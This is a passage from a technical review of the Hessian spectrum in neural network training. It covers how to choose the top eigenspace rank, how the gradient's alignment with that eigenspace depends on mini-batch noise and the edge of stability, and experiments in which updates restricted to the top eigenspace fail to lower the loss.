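| Keep 50% of the trace | 749 |
| Keep 90% of the trace | about 237,000 |

If the spectrum has a gap, that is the best place to cut. The 1/i spectrum has no gap, so the first row of the table means little. Even a large gap doesn't show that the bulk is negligible. If ten eigenvalues equal 1 and a million equal 0.0001, the bulk still holds 91% of the trace.

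A threshold on the share of the squared norm is suitable when the goal is to approximate the matrix itself, but it is easy to meet. In the example, the largest eigenvalue alone accounts for 61% of the squared norm. The stable rank, usually defined as the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, has the same weakness. It is 1.6 here, even though all million eigenvalues are nonzero. When the stable rank is low, a few eigenvalues account for most of the squared norm, but the others may still contribute most of the sum of the eigenvalues. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (Bolshim and Kugaevskikh, 2026) uses stable rank as one of several diagnostics for the curvature between layers.

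For random moves, the natural rule is to choose k so that the top k eigenvalues make up a set share of the trace, but this may require an impractically large k. Storing 237,000 eigenvectors with a million entries each takes almost a terabyte at four bytes per number, so adding the average bulk eigenvalue is usually better. The rule also fails when H has large negative eigenvalues. With eigenvalues 10 and −9, the trace is 1, and the rank-1 truncation holds 1,000% of it. Using the sum of absolute eigenvalues instead avoids this cancellation, and a user can estimate that sum from the spectral density.

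The most direct way to choose the rank is to set a tolerance on the quantity the user needs. To limit the error in the predicted loss to ε for every move of length R or less, the user keeps every eigenvalue larger in magnitude than 2ε/R². This rule is based on the worst possible move, which may be very different from the moves that occur. In the rounding example, with R² = 100 and ε = 0.001, the user would have to keep 49,999 eigenvectors. But the loss rises by only 0.00072 on average, so predicting no rise would meet the tolerance on average.

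Cheng and colleagues found that the direction of the move matters in a related problem. They asked how many random directions an optimizer must be free to use before it can reach a low loss. When only the length R of the move from the starting point to the solution is known, their estimate is

r_eff = Σᵢ λᵢR² / (λᵢR² + 2ε)

Each eigenvalue counts as nearly 1 if it is far above 2ε/R² and as nearly 0 if it is far below. With R = 1 and ε = 0.001, the 1/i spectrum gives a total of about 3,800, compared with 499 for the truncation, because hundreds of thousands of small eigenvalues each add a fraction. A second formula also uses the move's component along each eigenvector. In the reported experiments, it closely tracked the number of directions at which training began to succeed. When direction mattered, it did substantially better than estimates that ignored direction.

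### Setting a tolerance on performance

In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) chose k by measuring network performance. They took the change in weights from a reference point, such as the initial weights, to the trained weights, and kept only its components along the top k eigenvectors. They then recorded the smallest k for which the resulting network met a performance target. The eigenvectors were those of the Hessian of the squared difference between a network's outputs and those of the trained network. On the training examples, this Hessian equals G for squared loss.

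In one experiment, small "student" networks learned to reproduce a fixed "teacher" network with ten hidden units. While the student was narrower than the teacher, each extra hidden unit raised k, the number of directions needed, by 10.8. Beyond that width, each unit added 21 parameters but raised k by only 1.7. For a fixed and known task, k therefore almost levelled off, at least for moderate targets.

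Matveev and colleagues trained five networks with between 26,506 and 152,970 parameters on images of handwritten digits, and the k required to reach a target accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. All five networks had ten classes, so the number of classes would be a poor guide to k for this purpose. The highest target accuracy was 92%, close to what a linear classifier achieves, and even 12,000 eigenvectors did not quite restore the networks' final accuracies of 95% to 97%. These results come from one training run per width. For small k, the reconstructed weights may also lie so far from the trained ones that the Hessian at the trained weights may no longer describe the loss there.

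Ranking the eigenvectors by eigenvalue also kept more of them than necessary. In the quadratic model, leaving out direction i adds an error of ½λᵢ(uᵢᵀδ)², where δ is the whole move. An eigenvalue of 10 with a component of 0.01 gives an error of 0.0005, while an eigenvalue of 0.1 with a component of 1 gives 0.05, a hundred times as much. When Matveev and colleagues ranked directions by this error, the required k in the teacher–student experiment fell by about half.

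The better ranking requires knowing δ in advance, and it can only reorder eigenvectors already computed. A Lanczos run aimed at the top eigenspace could miss an eigenvector that has a small eigenvalue but along which δ has a large component.

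## Checking whether the gradient lies in the top eigenspace

The third premise is that the gradient lies mostly in the top eigenspace. This has held in most measurements of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random sample of the data, called a mini-batch. It can fail for the same network at nearly the same parameters when each step uses all the data. The measured fraction of the gradient in the top eigenspace therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the loss.

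### Two measures of alignment

If the gradient pointed in a random direction, the fraction f_top = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖² from the first section would have an expected value of k/p, or about 0.0001 for k = 10 eigenvectors and p = 90,000 parameters. Even an f_top of 0.1 is therefore far above chance.

Computing f_top requires the top k eigenvectors. Gur-Ari and colleagues also used a cheaper measure that takes a single Hessian-vector product:

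overlap(g, Hg) = gᵀHg / (‖g‖ ‖Hg‖)

The overlap is the cosine of the angle between g and Hg. Multiplying g by H stretches its components in the top eigenspace most, so Hg usually lies mostly in that space. When it does, g can be nearly parallel to Hg only if g also lies mostly in that space. If the bulk had exactly zero curvature, the overlap could be at most √f_top, so an overlap of 0.9 would mean that f_top is at least 0.81.

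The guarantee no longer holds once the bulk has some curvature. In the two-parameter example from the first section, with eigenvalues 4 and 2 and k = 1, a gradient along (1, 0) has an overlap of 0.95 but an f_top of only 0.5. A gradient along (1, −1) has an overlap of 1 and an f_top of 0, because it is an eigenvector but not the top one. A high overlap is good evidence of alignment only if someone has computed f_top directly in a similar case.

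Some papers report ‖g_top‖ / ‖g‖ without the squares, which is easy to confuse with f_top. A ratio of 0.95 is an f_top of 0.90, and a ratio of 0.3 is an f_top of 0.09. A gradient spread evenly over ten eigenvectors has 1/10 of its squared norm along each, which corresponds to a cosine of √0.1, or about 0.32. In *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026) measured an average cosine of about 0.26 between the gradient and the leading eigenvector of a ten-class network. This roughly agrees with the 2018 work, but they compared the cosine with the squared value, 1/10, and considered it well above what they expected from that work.

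### The measurements of 2018

Gur-Ari and colleagues trained three main networks with SGD: a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes, so they set k to 10. SGD used mini-batches, but they computed g and H from the whole training set. In all three networks, f_top started small and rose quickly to a value close to 1.

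The most detailed results are for the fully connected network. Before training, the top 20 eigenvectors together held 20% of the gradient's squared length, about 900 times what they would hold of a random direction. After 50 steps, the top ten held 93% and the next ten held 1%. Within the top ten, the gradient was spread over many eigenvectors and did not become concentrated in one.

They then measured the overlap in a wider range of cases, averaging over the last 1,000 steps of training. The last column below gives the squared overlap, which would be a lower bound on f_top if the bulk were exactly flat.

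| Data | Network | Variation | Mean overlap | Overlap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No hidden layer | – | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | Softplus units | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | Learning rate 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | Batch size 256 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | Random labels | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | Random labels | 0.86 | 0.74 |
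| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | Dropout, batch normalization, extra layer | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | Adam | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Noisy sine curve | Fully connected | Batch size 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Even the lowest values are compatible with a gradient that lies entirely in the top eigenspace. If the top eigenvalues are proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the gradient has equal components along their eigenvectors, the overlap is about √(3/4), or 0.87. It is below 1 because H scales the components by different amounts.

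The group also plotted f_top for six of the nine cases, including one with random labels and the one with Adam. In all six, the gradient entered the top eigenspace early and stayed there, so the result is well supported for small image classifiers. However, all of these runs used mini-batches, which later turned out to matter a lot.

A high f_top is weak evidence about Adam's steps, because they are not multiples of the gradient. On a network almost identical to the fully connected one above, Marjankowska and colleagues found an average cosine of only about 0.05 between Adam's updates and the leading eigenvector, compared with 0.26 for the gradient. Squaring these cosines gives the leading eigenvector's share of the squared norm, which is roughly 0.3% for the update and 7% for the gradient. They suggest momentum is the likely cause, because in their setting the current gradient has a weight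 of 0.1 in the average that Adam follows, and earlier gradients make up the rest.

### How long the top eigenspace lasts

If the top eigenspace changed completely every few steps, the gradient could always lie in it while training still explored the whole parameter space. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore compared the top eigenspaces at two different steps. For each of the k top eigenvectors at the later step, they computed the share of its squared length that lies in the earlier eigenspace, then averaged the k shares. The average is 1 if the two spaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

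After about the first 100 steps, the top ten-dimensional eigenspace overlapped substantially with its later versions, even over intervals much longer than the preceding training. The space spanned by the next ten eigenvectors lost its overlap quickly. The average overlap stayed roughly level for top eigenspaces of up to nine dimensions and began to fall at ten, which suggests that the lasting space has nine dimensions, one fewer than the number of classes. Individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within that space.

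A high overlap between neighbouring steps is only weak evidence that the top eigenspace is stable over many steps. If a single top eigenvector turns by 0.01 radians per step, always in the same direction, successive versions have an overlap of 0.9999, but after 157 steps the eigenvector is perpendicular to where it started. *Taming Curvature* (2026) used the exact Hessian of a four-layer transformer to show that its top eigenvector usually turned by less than 0.1 radians between successive steps, but an eigenvector turning by 0.1 radians per step in a constant direction would turn through a right angle within 16 steps.

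Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, point out that a small enough learning rate pushes the step-to-step overlap towards 1 in any smooth network. They correct for this by dividing the change in the eigenspace by the distance the parameters moved:

instability = √(1 − overlap) / ‖θ − θ′‖

On a two-layer fully connected network and a two-layer convolutional network, nearly every dimension tested had an overlap close to 1, but only dimension 9 also had consistently low instability. Both networks had ten classes, so this agrees with the drop after 9 in the 2018 data. In a three-layer convolutional network with batch normalization, no top eigenspace stabilized, although the step-to-step overlap was again close to 1. That network also lacked the stabilizing gap in eigenvalues that the other two had.

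The optimizer also affects how much the leading eigenvector changes during training. Marjankowska and colleagues followed single eigenvectors through 100,000 steps on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. Their baseline was the average cosine between the leading eigenvectors of independently initialized networks, about 0.05. Under SGD, the leading eigenvector changed more slowly as training went on, and its cosine with its earlier direction stayed above the baseline. Under Adam, that cosine fell to about the baseline over long enough intervals. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for parameters whose neighbours also have low loss, gave intermediate results.

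Adam also concentrated the leading eigenvector on a few weights. The sum of the fourth powers of its entries rose to about 0.1, the value for a unit vector spread evenly over ten entries. The eigenvector stayed spread over thousands of weights under SGD.

These results don't contradict a stable top eigenspace, since individual eigenvectors can change a lot while staying within it. But the 2018 comparisons of eigenspaces over time used networks trained with SGD, so anyone who computes top eigenvectors once and reuses them during training with Adam should first check that their span hasn't changed.

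### Curvature times displacement

The gradient can favour the top eigenspace even when most of the distance still to travel lies elsewhere. Near a minimum the loss is approximately quadratic. If cᵢ is the displacement from the minimum along the i-th eigenvector, then the gradient component along that eigenvector is λᵢcᵢ, and

f_top = (λ₁²c₁² + … + λ_k²c_k²) / (λ₁²c₁² + … + λ_p²c_p²)

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, start their analysis from this expression, which weights the squared displacement along each eigenvector in proportion to the squared eigenvalue. The loss, ½Σλᵢcᵢ², weights it only in proportion to the eigenvalue.

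Suppose the Hessian has eigenvalues of 1,000 and 1, and the parameters are displaced from the minimum by 0.001 along the steep direction and 1 along the flat one. Both gradient components equal 1, so the steep direction accounts for half of the squared gradient (f_top = 0.5). It accounts for only 0.1% of the remaining loss, contributing 0.0005 while the flat direction contributes 0.5.

With a small learning rate, full-batch gradient descent shrinks displacements along steep directions first, so the gradient ends up in the bulk. Gur-Ari and colleagues considered this argument in 2018 and rejected it for the spectrum as a whole. In their softmax model the bulk is exactly flat, so the gradient has no component there. They also doubted that a linear approximation would stay valid over many steps. But a real network's bulk is rarely exactly flat, and in later experiments the gradient moved into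 it.

The gradient need not lie mainly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. AliAhmad and Shukla (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, rank each eigenvector by its share of the squared gradient, (uᵢᵀg)²/‖g‖², and keep the smallest set whose shares reach a chosen total. They study networks trained to satisfy differential equations, whose losses have both very large and very small curvatures. Their method needs every eigenvector of H, which limits it to small networks. For larger networks, a Lanczos run started from the gradient gives a rough estimate of these shares. Its first step gives the cosine of the angle between g and Hg, which is α₁/√(α₁² + β₁²).

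### Switching between mini-batches and all the data

Song, Ahn and Yun (ICLR 2025) tested whether mini-batch noise causes the alignment. They trained a three-layer tanh network on 5,000 MNIST images with batches of 50 and a learning rate of 0.01, and measured the gradient of the full training loss. The unsquared fraction stayed near 1. At step 20,000 they switched to full-batch gradient descent at the same learning rate, and the fraction quickly fell to almost 0. When they made the opposite switch in another run, it quickly rose to almost 1.

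Full-batch training with a small learning rate also showed no alignment between the gradient and the top eigenspace in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 or in a two-layer transformer that classified film reviews. Yet the full-batch and mini-batch runs followed nearly the same path through parameter space. The gradient can therefore lie almost entirely inside or outside the top eigenspace at nearly the same point, depending on how the optimizer got there.

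The experiment is convincing about the cause because the switch changed only the batch. But the training sets had only up to 5,000 examples, and the main runs used squared loss. Language models with thousands of output classes could behave differently.

Marjankowska and colleagues also saw the alignment change abruptly when they increased the batch to the full 60,000 images. That comparison is harder to interpret because the runs also differ in how far training had progressed. To keep the amount of data processed constant, they trained for only 213 steps with the full batch, compared with 100,000 steps with batches of 128.

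### How little noise it takes

Song, Ahn and Yun reproduced the effect with a loss of two parameters:

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

The steep direction is x and the flat one is y. To imitate mini-batches, they wrote L as the average of two losses, L + 100xy and L − 100xy, and ran each SGD step on one of the two, chosen at random. Both methods started at (1, 1) with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

Full-batch descent multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.9999 at each step. The gradient is (1000x, y), so f_top starts very close to 1. It drops below one half after 66 steps and is 0.0007 after 100. By then y has moved only 1% of the way to the minimum, and almost all of the remaining distance is in the flat direction.

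The mini-batch update adds a random term to each coordinate:

x ← 0.9x ± 0.01y

y ← 0.9999y ± 0.01x

The two signs in a given step are the same. Since the sign is random, the cross term averages out when x is squared. While y changes slowly, the mean of x² therefore settles where

mean of x² = 0.81 × (mean of x²) + 0.0001y²

which gives 0.0001y²/0.19, or 0.000526y². A typical x is thus only 2.3% of y. But the curvature multiplies it by 1,000, so the mean squared gradient is 526y² along x and y² along y. The steep direction's share is 526/527, or 99.8%.

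Noise alone maintains this value. x fluctuates around zero, so the average slope in the steep direction is zero. The steep direction still accounts for about 34% of the loss, since it contributes ½ × 1000 × 0.000526y² = 0.26y² and the flat direction contributes 0.5y². That part of the loss would vanish if the noise stopped, but further steps along x can't reduce it while the noise continues.

The switch also occurs with the same numbers. If the optimizer starts using both losses at every step, x shrinks by a tenth each time, and f_top typically falls below one half within about 30 steps, while y changes by 0.3%. If x is zero and the optimizer goes back to choosing between them at random, the first step moves x to ±0.01y, which makes the gradient along x 10y and f_top 99%.

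The 99.8% figure is calculated from average squared gradients, and the fraction varies from step to step. Whenever x passes close to zero, the gradient briefly lies mostly along the flat direction. If x is roughly normally distributed, f_top is below one half at about one step in thirty, so a measurement at a single checkpoint can be misleading.

Lowering the learning rate weakens the alignment only slowly. At 10⁻⁶, a hundredth of the original rate, the same calculation still gives 83%. A small learning rate therefore doesn't prevent noise-driven alignment if the curvatures differ by a factor of 1,000.

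Deng and colleagues extend the analysis to quadratic losses in many dimensions with more general noise. For alignment below a certain threshold, they derive a critical learning rate that depends on the current position. The expected alignment falls at the next step if the learning rate is below this critical value and rises if it is above. Once alignment is very high, it tends to fall at any learning rate. With a constant learning rate and a distant starting point, alignment therefore declines at first and then levels off at a high value, which approaches 1 as the gap between the top and bulk eigenvalues widens.

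The initial decline in f_top doesn't match the 2018 networks, where f_top started small and rose. A quadratic started far from its minimum begins with large displacements along steep directions, while a randomly initialized network need not resemble any fixed quadratic. The theory also lets the dimension of the top eigenspace grow in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas the networks' top eigenspace had ten dimensions out of millions. The theory is better evidence for how noise sustains alignment than for how alignment first arises.

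Real mini-batch noise may be even more concentrated in the top eigenspace than the two-parameter model suggests. Liao and Kyrillidis compared the Hessian with the covariance of single-example gradients, which determines the noise in a random batch. In their ten-class networks, the top nine eigenvectors of the two matrices spanned nearly the same space. So the noise is strongest in the directions where curvature magnifies its effect on the gradient.

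### The edge of stability

The gradient can also align with the top eigenspace in full-batch training, if the learning rate is large. On a quadratic, gradient descent converges only if λ is below 2/η, because of the factor 1 − ηλ from the first section. In neural networks, the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue) often rises during full-batch training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays near that value. Cohen and colleagues named this the edge of stability in 2021. According to AliAhmad and Shukla, the sharpness may exceed 2/η for a while, and the loss may rise for a few steps but still fall over the longer run.

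At the limit, the factor 1 − ηλ equals −1, so the displacement along the top eigenvector changes sign at every step without shrinking. In the two-parameter loss, this happens at a learning rate of 0.002. If x alternates between 0.01 and −0.01 while y is 1, the gradient is (±10, 1) and f_top is 99%, even without noise. As y shrinks, f_top gets closer to 100%.

Song, Ahn and Yun observed this with the same MNIST network. At a learning rate of 0.1, the stability limit is 20. As the sharpness approached 20, the unsquared fraction rose to nearly 1 and stayed there. At a learning rate of 0.01, where the limit is 200, full-batch training had shown no alignment. They found a similar pattern for the updates of SAM, which has its own stability limit.

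On a quadratic with curvature above 2/η, the jumps would grow forever. In a network, the curvature changes with the parameters, which can bring the sharpness back down before training diverges.

Mini-batches lower the limit. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) traces this to the way curvature varies between batches. If a batch has curvature h along the top eigenvector, one step multiplies the squared displacement by (1 − ηh)², and the average of this factor is

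(1 − ηλ)² + η² × (variance of h)

Suppose ηh has a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Without the variation, each step would multiply the mean squared displacement by 0.81. With it, the factor is 1.06, so the mean squared displacement grows even though the average curvature is below 2/η. A sharpness somewhat below 2/η therefore does not rule out instability as a cause of alignment in mini-batch training.

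Two further measurements help to interpret a high f_top. The first compares the sharpness with 2/η to show whether the optimizer is near the stability limit. The second takes some full-batch steps at a much smaller learning rate, which lets displacements along the steep directions decay. If f_top drops sharply while the parameters barely move, noise or oscillation was keeping the gradient aligned with the top eigenspace. In the two-parameter loss, 100 such steps are plenty, but a network needs several times 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is now the smaller learning rate and λ is the smallest eigenvalue in the top eigenspace.

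### Solvable models in which SGD aligns

Alignment does not always need noise or oscillation. *High-Dimensional SGD Aligns with Emerging Outlier Eigenspaces* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2024) proves alignment for two models simple enough to analyse in full. In the first, the inputs come from k Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, one per class, with small spread and linearly independent centres. SGD trains a softmax classifier without hidden layers on one fresh example per step, with weight decay and a learning rate of order 1/d. After a number of steps proportional to d, the weight vector for each class lies almost wholly in the span of the top k eigenvectors of that class's block of the Hessian, with probability approaching 1 as d grows. The remaining error shrinks with the spread of the clusters.

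The formulas for the gradient and the Hessian explain this. On an example with input a, the gradient for the weights of class c is (p_c − y_c)a, where p_c is the predicted probability and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. Training therefore adds multiples of the inputs to the weights, and the inputs are close to the cluster centres. Weight decay removes what remains of the random initial weights. The Hessian block for these weights is the average of p_c(1 − p_c)aaᵀ, so its eigenvectors with large eigenvalues also lie in the span of the centres.

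The second model is a network with a hidden layer, and its data form four clusters in two classes that no linear classifier can separate. The weights of each hidden unit align with the top two eigenvectors of their block, and the output weights align with the top four eigenvectors of theirs.

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that the weight vector aligns with the top eigenspace, whereas f_top describes the gradient, though the theorem is often cited alongside the 2018 measurements. Their alignment holds block by block, while the 2018 work used the eigenvectors of the whole Hessian. They also use the unsquared ratio.

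The models also differ from real networks in that everything worth learning lies in the few directions that the cluster centres span, which are also the steep ones. There is almost nothing to learn in the bulk, much as in the softmax model of Gur-Ari and colleagues. In the networks of Song, Ahn and Yun, however, full-batch descent with small steps kept lowering the loss while its gradient lay in the bulk, so the flat directions were still useful for learning.

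Alignment in these models also doesn't mean that training has succeeded. In the four-cluster problem, SGD sometimes settles on a classifier that recognizes only some of the clusters. The output block of the Hessian then has fewer than four outlier eigenvalues, and the output weights align with that smaller eigenspace just as closely.

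## Testing whether steps in the top eigenspace lower the loss

Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred from the gradient's alignment with the top eigenspace that steps confined to that space should lower the loss almost as much as full steps, provided the linear approximation holds. One can test this by projecting every update onto the top eigenspace. In networks whose gradients were already well aligned with that space, the loss did not keep falling under the projected updates.

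### Training with one part of the update removed

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, trained networks with SGD until the gradient aligned with the top eigenspace. They then compared ordinary SGD with two modified updates:

top-only: θ ← θ − ηPg

bulk-only: θ ← θ − η(I − P)g

Here g is the mini-batch gradient and P = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u_k u_kᵀ is the projection onto the top eigenspace, where k is the number of classes. P was recomputed at every top-only step, so outdated eigenvectors can't explain the outcome.

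The switch happened once a running average of ‖g_top‖/‖g‖ for the full training loss passed 0.95, which corresponds to an f_top (the squared fraction) of about 0.90. The average used a smoothing factor of 0.9. The main runs used squared loss and batches of 50.

| Network | Training data | k | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers, width 200, tanh | 5,000 MNIST images | 10 | 0.01 |
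| Convolutional, 3 layers, width 32, ReLU | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 10 | 0.001 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, width 64, 8 heads | 1,000 film-review sentences | 2 | 0.001 |

In all three networks, the top-only updates did not lower the training loss any further, and over long runs the loss rose slowly. The bulk-only updates lowered it about as fast as ordinary SGD, even though they discarded most of each step. The networks still had much room to improve, since training accuracy at the switch was only about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer. After the switch, the top-only runs stayed close to where they were in parameter space, while the bulk-only and SGD runs moved away at similar speeds.

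Top-only training also stalled with cross-entropy loss and in two standard image architectures, VGG11 and ResNet8. Song's group reported no bulk-only runs for these cases. On the full MNIST dataset, bulk-only training matched SGD in both training loss and test accuracy.

Two later studies repeated the test under other conditions. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, varied when the switch happened. A top-only run that began at step 30 made progress until about step 50 and then stalled, so the top eigenspace is useful briefly at the start. They confirmed the original result for later switches. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) studied Local SGD, in which several workers train copies of a model separately and average them at intervals. Training stalled or diverged with only the top part of each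 averaged update, while using only the bulk part matched the standard method and was sometimes slightly faster.

The agreement between these studies makes the result convincing for small classifiers with k near the number of classes. It doesn't show that every top eigenspace is too small to train in, since a large enough k would include the directions needed to lower the loss. None of these studies trained a language model only in the top eigenspace with k near its vocabulary size, where the measured spectrum has a break.

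The result also doesn't rule out training in a few dimensions. Song and colleagues point to a 2023 experiment in which Li and others trained a ResNet8 on CIFAR-10 in a 15-dimensional subspace without losing test accuracy. Li's group chose the subspace from the path of an earlier training run, and such a path may lie mostly along flat directions.

### The edge of stability and SAM

Song's group ran the same test at the edge of stability, where gradients align with the top eigenspace even in full-batch training. They trained the fully connected network at a learning rate of 0.1 and switched to top-only or bulk-only updates at step 2,500. The top-only run stalled again, while the bulk-only run lowered the loss about as fast as ordinary gradient descent. When they combined a large learning rate with mini-batches, top-only training raised the loss.

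They repeated the comparison with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which takes the gradient at a nearby point uphill from the current parameters, here at a distance of 0.1. The learning rate was 0.01. By the switch at step 5,000, SAM's updates lay almost entirely in the top eigenspace, yet removing the part outside it stopped the loss from falling. These runs used all the data at each step, so mini-batch noise can't be the only reason that steps in the top eigenspace fail to lower the loss. Oscillation across a steep direction also makes them fail, because each step largely undoes the one before.

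### Effective learning rates for momentum and Adam

Momentum and Adam updates are less aligned with the top eigenspace than the gradient is. On the fully connected network, the top eigenspace held 25% to 64% of the squared length of the momentum updates and 0.3% to 25% for Adam. Projecting either optimizer's updates onto the top eigenspace again stopped the loss from falling. This is less surprising than the SGD result, especially for Adam, whose updates lose at least three quarters of their squared length in the projection.

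To compare the optimizers, Song and colleagues defined an effective learning rate for each part of the gradient:

η_top = (θₜ − θₜ₊₁)ᵀg_top / ‖g_top‖²

η_bulk = (θₜ − θₜ₊₁)ᵀg_bulk / ‖g_bulk‖²

For plain gradient descent, both equal η. The table gives the averages over the first 1,000 full-batch steps. The learning rate for gradient descent was 0.01 for the fully connected network and the transformer and 0.001 for the convolutional network. Adam's learning rates were a tenth of these.

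| Optimizer | Fully connected: top | Fully connected: bulk | Convolutional: top | Convolutional: bulk | Transformer: top | Transformer: bulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| With momentum | 0.0012 | 0.1005 | 0.0010 | 0.0101 | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.3317 | 0.4021 | 0.0191 | 0.0289 | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
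| Adam | 0.0356 | 0.7301 | 0.0046 | 0.0802 | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

The momentum row follows from how momentum of 0.9 adds up past gradients, with weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. If the gradient keeps the same direction, the weights sum to 10, so the effective learning rate is ten times the nominal one, as in the bulk of both image networks. If the gradient changes sign at every step, the sum is 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or about 0.53. Momentum therefore amplifies steady movement along flat directions and damps oscillation along steep ones.

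Training was faster where the bulk rate was higher. This supports the projection experiments, but it is weaker evidence because the optimizers also differ in other ways. The top rates also fluctuated widely. For Adam on the transformer, the top rate had a mean of 0.0004 and a standard deviation of 0.0101, so the ratio between its top and bulk rates is unreliable.

### How much loss each direction can still remove

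The top eigenspace can hold nearly all of the gradient but little of the loss that training could still remove. Near a minimum with positive curvature, let gᵢ be the gradient component along eigenvector uᵢ. Moving a distance s along uᵢ changes the loss by

gᵢs + ½λᵢs²

The best choice is s = −gᵢ/λᵢ, which is the Newton step in that direction. It lowers the loss by

gᵢ² / (2λᵢ)

For equal gradient components, a direction with 1,000 times the curvature therefore has a thousandth of the removable loss. If all the top eigenvalues are r times as large as all the bulk ones, the top eigenspace's share of the removable loss is

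f_top / [f_top + r(1 − f_top)]

| f_top | r = 10 | r = 100 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

When f_top is 0.9, close to the switching threshold in the experiments, and curvature is a hundred times higher in the top eigenspace than in the bulk, only 8% of the removable loss lies in the top eigenspace. Real bulks contain many different eigenvalues, including zero and negative ones, for which the formula doesn't hold. The table therefore gives a rough size for the effect but can't predict it for a particular network.

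The two-parameter loss from the previous section, ½(1000x² + y²), shows how this fits with the one-step estimate. At (0.01, 0.5), a point that Song and colleagues use, the gradient is (10, 0.5) and f_top is 0.998. A full-batch step with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ lowers the loss by 0.0095 along x and by 0.000025 along y. The 2018 inference is correct for this step, because x, the steep direction, accounts for 99.7% of the drop.

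But only 0.05 of the total loss of 0.175 lies along x, and most of that 0.05 is gone after ten steps. Movement along y is slow but can continue for much longer, and after about 2,550 steps it has removed more than 0.05 of the loss.

### Why noise cancels the predicted decrease

Mini-batch noise worsens the problem by repeatedly pushing the parameters back up the steep direction. Song and colleagues expected the second-order term in the Taylor expansion to be small because the loss fell almost steadily in two of their main runs. But a steady fall in the total loss doesn't show that the term is small within the top eigenspace.

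In the two-parameter example, each mini-batch adds either 100y or −100y to the slope along x. The first-order estimate for the change in loss from a step along x is −η(1000x)² = −100x². The second-order term depends on the mean squared mini-batch slope:

½ × 1000 × η² × [(1000x)² + (100y)²] = 5x² + 0.05y²

The expected change is therefore −95x² + 0.05y². Noise keeps the average of x² near 0.000526y², where the two terms cancel. Steps along x then make no progress on average, while steps along y each lower the loss by about 0.0001y². The first-order estimate for the whole step is a drop of 0.0527y², which is more than 500 times too large.

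Deng and colleagues, in their analysis of SGD on quadratic losses, turned this balance into a condition on the learning rate. Let κᵢ² be the variance of the gradient noise along uᵢ. An update confined to a set S of eigenvectors lowers the expected loss only if

η < 2 Σ gᵢ² / Σ λᵢ(gᵢ² + κᵢ²)

with both sums over S. This follows from the same calculation as above. (The formula in the paper's opening summary has one factor of λᵢ too many in the gradient term of the denominator. Without noise, the version here gives the familiar limit of 2/λ for a single direction.)

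Noise in a steep direction lowers the learning-rate limit most, because λᵢ multiplies the variance. At the typical values in the example, the limit is 0.0001 for steps along x and about 0.32 for steps along y. At any learning rate between these limits, top-only steps raise the expected loss and bulk-only steps lower it. The example's learning rate of 0.0001 equals the lower limit, so top-only training stalls instead of diverging.

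Deng's group proved that such an interval exists whenever alignment is below a critical value, which approaches 1 as the ratio of the smallest top eigenvalue to the largest bulk eigenvalue grows. When this ratio is large, the interval therefore exists at almost any alignment. The theory assumes a fixed quadratic with positive curvature everywhere, so it explains how the experimental result can arise but does not predict the limits for a real network.

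### A valley with a sloping floor

Song and colleagues describe the loss surface as a valley. The walls are steep along the top eigenspace, and the floor slopes gently down along some direction in the bulk. Noise keeps the parameters slightly up one wall, where the gradient points mostly across the valley. Updates restricted to the top eigenspace move back and forth between the walls, while updates restricted to the bulk move along the floor.

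One control run fits this picture well. With full-batch training and a small learning rate, the parameters should settle on the floor, and they barely moved after a switch to steps restricted to the top eigenspace.

A valley with straight walls is still too simple a model. In the two-parameter example, bulk-only updates would leave x fixed, so the loss could never fall below 500x². In the real networks, the loss fell about as fast as under SGD for thousands of bulk-only steps. Either little of the loss came from the top eigenspace when the bulk-only updates began, or that eigenspace rotated enough for later bulk steps to remove it.

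### The top eigenspace and sharpness

The top part of the update may do little to lower the loss, but it affects the sharpness. In Song's experiments, top-only updates lowered the sharpness, and bulk-only updates raised it faster than SGD did. At the edge of stability, bulk-only training pushed the sharpness above 2/η. This need not cause immediate divergence, because bulk-only steps don't move along the sharpest directions. On a quadratic with a fixed top eigenspace, bulk-only training is stable as long as the largest bulk eigenvalue is below 2/η.

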